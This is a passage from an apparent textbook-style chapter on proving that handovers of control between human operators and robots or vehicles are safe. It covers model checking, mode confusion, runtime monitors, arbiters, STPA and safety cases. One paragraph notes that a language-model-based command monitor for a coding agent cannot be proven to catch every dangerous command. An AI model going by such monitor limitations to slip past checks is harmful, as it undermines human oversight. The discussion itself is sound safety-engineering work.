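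A software agent needs a similarly full log that preserves the user's instructions, the exact text of the approval prompt and what the agent then did. If the log records only that the user approved an action, nobody can tell whether she saw the actual command, a vague summary or a misleading description.

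## Showing that a system with changing roles is safe

Before a system goes into use, its designers have to show that its changes of control are safe. When roles can change freely, there are too many possible changes to test them all.

### Counting the changes

Suppose a rescue mission involves six functions: steering, speed, the camera, the route, the choice of the next room and contact with the base. If either the operator or the robot can hold each one, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to allocate them. Each allocation can change directly into any of the other 63, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible changes. If only one function can move at a time, there are still 64 × 6 = 384. Some failures appear only after two changes in a row, and without that limit there are 64 × 63 × 63 = 254,016 sequences of two changes.

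These figures don't account for timing or human error. A handover that works in an empty corridor may fail if it happens two seconds before a corner, or if the operator presses the wrong button.

Engineers could ignore the different types of change and simply count failures over many transfers. If each transfer fails independently with probability q, the chance of n transfers without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one transfer in a million fails, they need

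(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes about three million transfers without a failure. The real robot in Birmingham changed its level of autonomy about 15 times per run under mixed initiative, so it would need about 200,000 runs. If one transfer failed, the total would rise to about 4.7 million transfers. Showing the same for each of the 4,032 changes separately would take about 12 billion transfers.

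Even then, the result would hold only for missions like those tested, and a later software update could introduce a new fault.

### Checking every state of a small protocol

Model checking replaces this sampling with a complete search of a simplified system. Engineers list the states the system can be in and the events that lead from one state to another. A program then follows every possible sequence of events. If one leads to a forbidden state, the program prints that sequence.

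Take a robot and an operator's console that communicate by radio. The robot starts in control, and they follow these rules:

- **Request:** The robot may ask the operator to take over.
- **Take:** The operator presses a button, either to accept a request or to override the robot. The console sends a message and shows "waiting".
- **Release:** When the message arrives, the robot stops steering and sends a confirmation.
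- **Confirm:** When the confirmation arrives, the console tells the operator that she has control.
- **Timeout:** If no confirmation arrives within five seconds, the console tells her that the robot still has control.

The robot's record of who is driving has two possible values and the console has three displays. If the radio link carries at most one message at a time, it can hold a request, a take message, a confirmation or nothing. That makes no more than 24 combinations, which a computer can search almost instantly. One sequence goes wrong:

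| Event | Who the robot thinks has control | Who the operator thinks has control |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sends a request | Robot | Robot |
| The operator accepts | Robot | Robot, until she sees a confirmation |
| The robot receives her message, stops steering and sends a confirmation | Operator | Robot, until she sees a confirmation |
| The link drops the confirmation and the console times out | Operator | Robot |

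The human and the agent each now believe the other is in control, so nobody is steering. An override can lead to the same state without the first step. They also disagree briefly during every successful transfer, until the confirmation arrives, but here the disagreement persists.

A longer timeout would not help, because the confirmation is never going to arrive. A better protocol changes who lets go first:

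- The console tells the operator she has control as soon as she presses the button, and sends her steering commands in a continuous stream.
- The robot keeps steering until the first command arrives. If the stream then stops for a second, the robot takes control back and ends the transfer.
- The console tells her that the robot has control only after the robot confirms it.
- Each transfer has its own number, and both sides ignore messages from transfers that have ended.

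The robot now gives up control only during an open transfer, and the console shows the operator in control until the robot has closed that transfer. The robot and the operator can therefore no longer end up each relying on the other to steer. Without the numbers this could happen, because a delayed steering command might make the robot give up control again after the operator had stopped steering.

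The opposite mismatch, in which the operator and the robot both try to steer, can still happen. If the link fails while she is steering, the robot takes over after a second, but she may keep moving the joystick with no effect. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. If any message can get lost, no exchange of messages can guarantee that both sides change roles together, so the designer can only choose which mismatch to allow. It is usually safer for both to try to steer than for neither to, provided that only one of them controls the robot.

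This check assumes that the operator believes whatever the console shows. A real operator may misread the display, forget what it showed or never look at it.

### Looking for mode confusion

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) modelled an autopilot and a pilot's simplified idea of it side by side. A program then searched for any sequence of events after which the two conflicted.

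His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain set the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the limit was disarmed, the autopilot kept climbing past 5,000 feet. The captain noticed and intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

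Rushby assumed that a pilot would expect the limit to stay armed until the aircraft reached it or she cancelled it herself. The program found the fault in 0.24 seconds. He then tried a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed, which kept the limit armed until the aircraft reached the set height. The program found that telling the autopilot to hold its present height would now silently cancel the limit. After he corrected that, it found that if the pilot pressed the altitude button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off, she would think she had cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would still level off. The final version had only seven reachable states and no disagreements.

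Rushby also added a forgetful pilot, who could at any moment become mistaken about whether the limit was armed. This caused many errors until he gave her a light that showed the limit's status and had her check it before each action. But in the model she reads the light and acts in a single step, whereas the real captain acted a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon to have read anything.

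The method is good at finding faults but much weaker at proving that there are none. Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88, and he assumed a plausible set of pilot beliefs instead of measuring real ones. The model also left out attention and the difficulty of remembering the right procedure under stress. He considered the method a supplement to experiments with pilots, which are more realistic but cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the exhaustive search with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

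Mode confusion can originate in an ambiguous specification, before anyone writes the software. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 23 transitions for which a specification allowed more than one outcome, so two manufacturers could follow it and build systems that behaved differently. In another analysis, they found 52 transitions in which the interface gave the driver ambiguous information.

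### Adding human tasks and mistakes

Other researchers model what a person does as well as what she believes. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* and describe a car with simple cruise control. The model driver sets a cruising speed, then accelerates to get ahead of a merging car. When she sees a red light, she takes her foot off the accelerator. The car slows to its cruising speed and stays there, so it drives through the light.

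A competent driver might reasonably take each of these steps. She took over the speed by pressing the accelerator, but this left the cruise control on. When she lifted her foot to slow down, she gave control of the speed back to the software.

In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) studied mistakes by using software to add them to a model of correct behaviour. The model operator could skip a step, repeat one or do something that did not belong. They applied this method to a radiation machine similar to the Therac-25. The machine had a mild electron beam and a powerful X-ray beam, which needed a spreader in its path to protect the patient.

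Assuming the operator made no mistakes, the program searched 1,648 states and found no danger. When it allowed one mistake, it found a fatal sequence in which the operator chose X-rays by accident, noticed, went back and chose electrons. The spreader moved out of the way before the power had dropped, and the operator fired the beam. The researchers changed the design so that the beam could not become ready until its power was correct. In the model, the new version was safe with up to four mistakes.

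Allowing a single mistake in the new design raised the number of states to 114,708, about 70 times the number for correct use of the original design. In separate tests with up to eight mistakes, some models took more than an hour to check and exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory.

For changes of control, the types of mistake matter more than the number. The method did not include actions taken too early or too late, and acting late is the main danger when a car asks its driver to take over. The search also abandoned any sequence in which the operator met a situation outside her task model. People improvise in such situations, and an unexpected takeover request may well create one.

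### Planning for a particular operator

Engineers can have software compute the best possible plan for a given model of the operator, instead of checking a finished design. This is called synthesis. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues start from the observation that a human-in-the-loop system is correct only if both the automatic controller and the human act suitably.

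In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) planned flights for a surveillance drone. The drone flew most of the route itself, while the operator pointed the camera and had the drone circle again if the pictures were poor. At some points she also chose the next road. They modeled her as less accurate when she was busy or tired.

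They first assumed that they knew how likely she was to choose each road, and used a Markov decision process like the one in the Electric Elves. For a mission to three points, the fastest plan took about 400 units of time and entered dangerous zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones completely took at least 1,040 units. An operator could use this trade-off to decide how much risk to accept.

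They then dropped the assumption about her choices and treated the mission as a game in which the drone had to succeed whatever she chose. This makes the guarantee much stronger, but the plan has to allow for very unhelpful choices. If she never left the choice of road to the drone, the expected time in the worst case was about 3,500 units. As a compromise, Feng and colleagues suggest assuming that her probabilities lie within a range. A wider range gives a safer but slower plan.

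Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented the operator in these calculations, choosing numbers that fitted general findings about fatigue and workload. Similarly, Banik and Hovakimyan leave it to future work to match the override probability in the Flip-Team switching rule to real people.

### Limits that nobody can negotiate away

Designers can also make fewer functions negotiable. If they permanently assign three of the six-function robot's functions, the other three have only eight possible allocations and 56 possible changes from one allocation to another. If they allow only a complete switch between remote and autonomous driving, there are two changes to examine.

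This simplicity reduces flexibility, and some interventions are worth keeping. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018), which studies robots with formally specified tasks, notes that an operator's direct commands can help a robot through difficult situations. A designer can keep such interventions within fixed limits.

These limits are enforced by a runtime monitor, a simple, checked component that watches the system in operation and steps in when it is about to cross one. In the Simplex architecture, an early design of this kind, a complex controller does the normal work, and the monitor switches to a simple backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe.

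Suppose the robot moves at speed v, the monitor takes time τ to react, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate a. To stop in time, the monitor has to act when the distance to an obstacle falls to

vτ + v² / (2a)

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on who is steering, so one proof that the robot won't hit a wall covers all 64 allocations and every change between them, however often the operator and the robot override each other.

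The proof depends on the brakes, the sensor and the behaviour of the obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, she covers almost two metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the monitor has to act when she is about 3.6 metres away. If the obstacle is a glass door that the laser cannot detect, the monitor may not act at all.

The ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 is a monitor of this kind, but it pulls the aircraft up instead of braking. Bolton and colleagues describe others in industry and medicine, including a "protection envelope" around a device for recording patient data. The envelope ensured that correct use, in any of the patterns the researchers had modelled, could not corrupt the records.

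Limits are harder to set for software agents, because no physical measure like stopping distance can be used to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong file. The automatic check on Claude Code's commands acts as a monitor, but it uses a language model to decide, so nobody can prove that it will catch every dangerous command. Capping an agent's spending or giving it access only to a copy of a database is cruder but much easier to verify.

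A monitor can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a driver fails to respond to one takeover request in 100, and the backup fails one time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in a million requests. Testing the driver and the backup separately takes about 300 and 30,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing them together would take three million. If each separate result has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%. But the failures may share a cause. For example, thick smoke can both confuse the driver and blind the backup's sensors, in which case the two rates can't simply be multiplied.

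### Who watches the handover

When the monitor intervenes, it takes control from the operator or the robot, which adds another transfer that can go wrong. All three may also send commands to the motors at once. Engineers can handle this with an arbiter, a small component that passes on only one party's commands, following a fixed order of priority. Uber's test car in Tempe had no such order of priority for brake commands.

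The arbiter can check the handover as well as the commands. It could keep the old driver in control until the new one has sent a valid command, and stop the robot if neither sends one in time. It could also count changes of control and, after three reversals in ten seconds, for instance, stop the robot until both sides agree on who should drive.

Returning control after an emergency is just as delicate. If the monitor brakes at 1.6 metres and releases control at 1.61, the robot may jerk back and forth at the boundary. Releasing control only at 2.5 metres avoids this. In a passage that Rushby quotes, Leveson and Palmer warned that a similar gap might be needed to stop an autopilot from switching back and forth between modes. Whoever receives control must also be ready to take it. On Lion Air 610, MCAS repeatedly stopped and resumed its commands without checking whether the pilots understood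 what it was doing.

The arbiter can fail as well, and so can any component added to watch it. It is more practical to make the arbiter so small that engineers can check every state it can reach, much as they can for the radio protocol. They can also run two copies of it and stop the robot if their outputs differ. Stopping works for a slow robot on the ground, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause an accident. In these vehicles, the arbiter needs a backup that can keep operating.

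### Seeing a handover coming

A monitor acts at the last moment, when a person has little time to prepare. Planning ahead could make many of these interventions unnecessary. Wiehr and colleagues proposed a planner for cars that uses a simplified model of the world, including the car's position and speed and actions such as changing lanes. A second component compares the situations the planner predicts with a formal description of dangerous ones, and rates the route by how many dangerous situations it includes and how serious they are.

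Such a planner will raise false alarms, and because dangerous situations are rare, these can make up a large share of its warnings. Suppose a car checks 1,000 stretches of road, ten of which it cannot handle. If the planner detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it gives nine correct warnings and about ten false ones. A driver who finds that about half the warnings are needless may respond more slowly to the others. The designers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the planner would then miss more real dangers.

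Prediction therefore works best alongside a monitor. The planner can safely miss some problems if the monitor still protects the car, and it spares the driver some of the monitor's interruptions if it catches most problems early.

### Finding the hazards

Proofs and monitors protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers consider how each component could fail and what would follow. This misses many problems with changing roles, because a handover can fail even when every part works as designed. On Air France 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended.

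System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, starts from the commands that people and machines give instead. For each one, analysts ask in which circumstances it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to mistime it or to continue it for the wrong length of time. For the robot's takeover request, they might write:

| Problem with the request | Example |
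|---|---|
| The robot does not send it | The robot reaches stairs it cannot climb and tries anyway |
| The robot sends it when it should not | The operator is steering another robot past a victim |
| The timing is wrong | The request comes after the robot has started to slide |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The alarm ends before the operator finds the right screen |

The analysts then look for causes of each problem and turn it into a requirement. For the second problem, they might require the robot to stop and wait if the operator is busy with another robot. Leveson has also listed about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors. One is a mode change the operator did not command, like the one that surprised the MD-88 captain.

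STPA covers people, software and organisations in the same analysis, so it suits systems with changing roles. But it does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and its results depend on what the analysts can imagine.

### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It brings the different methods together and should reveal where they leave a gap. Part of one for the rescue robot might look like this:

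| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party's commands reach the wheels | Model checking of the arbiter and a proof of its code | The hardware runs the code correctly |
| The robot stops before hitting anyone, whoever is driving | The stopping-distance proof, with tests of brakes and sensors | The sensors detect people in smoke and dust |
| The operator is ready when she receives control, or the robot stops | Trials with tired and distracted rescuers | Real missions resemble the trials |
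| The design stays safe after updates | New proofs and tests for every version | Somebody checks which evidence an update affects |

The third claim is the hardest to support, because no analysis of the software can establish how rescuers behave when they are tired. A good safety case would document this limitation and include a plan to measure response times on real missions.

Several standards set out what such arguments should cover. For cars, ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronic systems, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, including foreseeable misuse by the driver. Both can apply to a bad handover, but ISO 21448 is often more relevant. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 describes what belongs in a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. For aircraft, ASTM F3269 covers the use of runtime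 monitors to limit functions that are too complex to verify fully.

These standards help with the parts of a mixed-initiative system, but engineers still have to argue that the negotiation of roles is safe. UL 4600 mostly avoids the problem by leaving out the supervising driver, and meeting a standard for monitors cannot show whether an operator understood why the monitor intervened.

A safety case can also simply confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had been prepared carelessly and had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service must be safe. One protection is to have independent reviewers try to disprove the argument.

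### Cheaper proofs and the people they leave out

Until recently, proving that software was correct took so much expert work that it was impractical for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

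Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why language models suit this work even though they make mistakes. A small program called the proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so the model can keep trying until it finds a valid one, and nobody has to trust the model's judgement that the proof is correct.

Arbiters, monitors and handover protocols are good candidates for such proofs because they are small and have clear requirements. Engineers could also redo the proofs after every update, but they could not feasibly rerun three million test transfers each time.

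According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that the programs will not crash in a modelled computing environment, for 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. A similar proof for a handover program would not rule out the program giving control to someone who is asleep.

The main objection to relying on proofs for systems with changing roles is that the code may be correct, but the model of the person remains an assumption. Agents that learn raise a similar problem, because a proof about the program that runs a neural network does not show what the network will decide, and further training can change its decisions. Mirsky and colleagues argue that a guarantee that holds in a formal model may fail when a language-model agent misunderstands an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool that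 has an unexpected effect.

A safety proof often does not need a model of the person or the agent. The stopping-distance argument holds whether the operator is alert, asleep or trying to hit the wall, and whether the robot's software has learned well or badly. Designers can prove the most important limits against every possible command, as Feng and colleagues did when they treated the operator as an opponent. They then need a realistic model of the operator only to estimate how well the mission will go. Where designers must assume something about the operator, such as a response within ten seconds, the system can measure whether the assumption holds and require less of the operator if it does not.

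This is a strong reply for a slow robot with good brakes, but it works only where the machine can block every dangerous command. Bolton and colleagues point out that in many systems a person can always cause a failure, as a pilot can always crash an aircraft. To prove that no command from the pilot could cause a crash, the designers would have to let software override her. She then couldn't correct the software if its sensors were wrong, as the pilots of Lion Air 610 needed to do.
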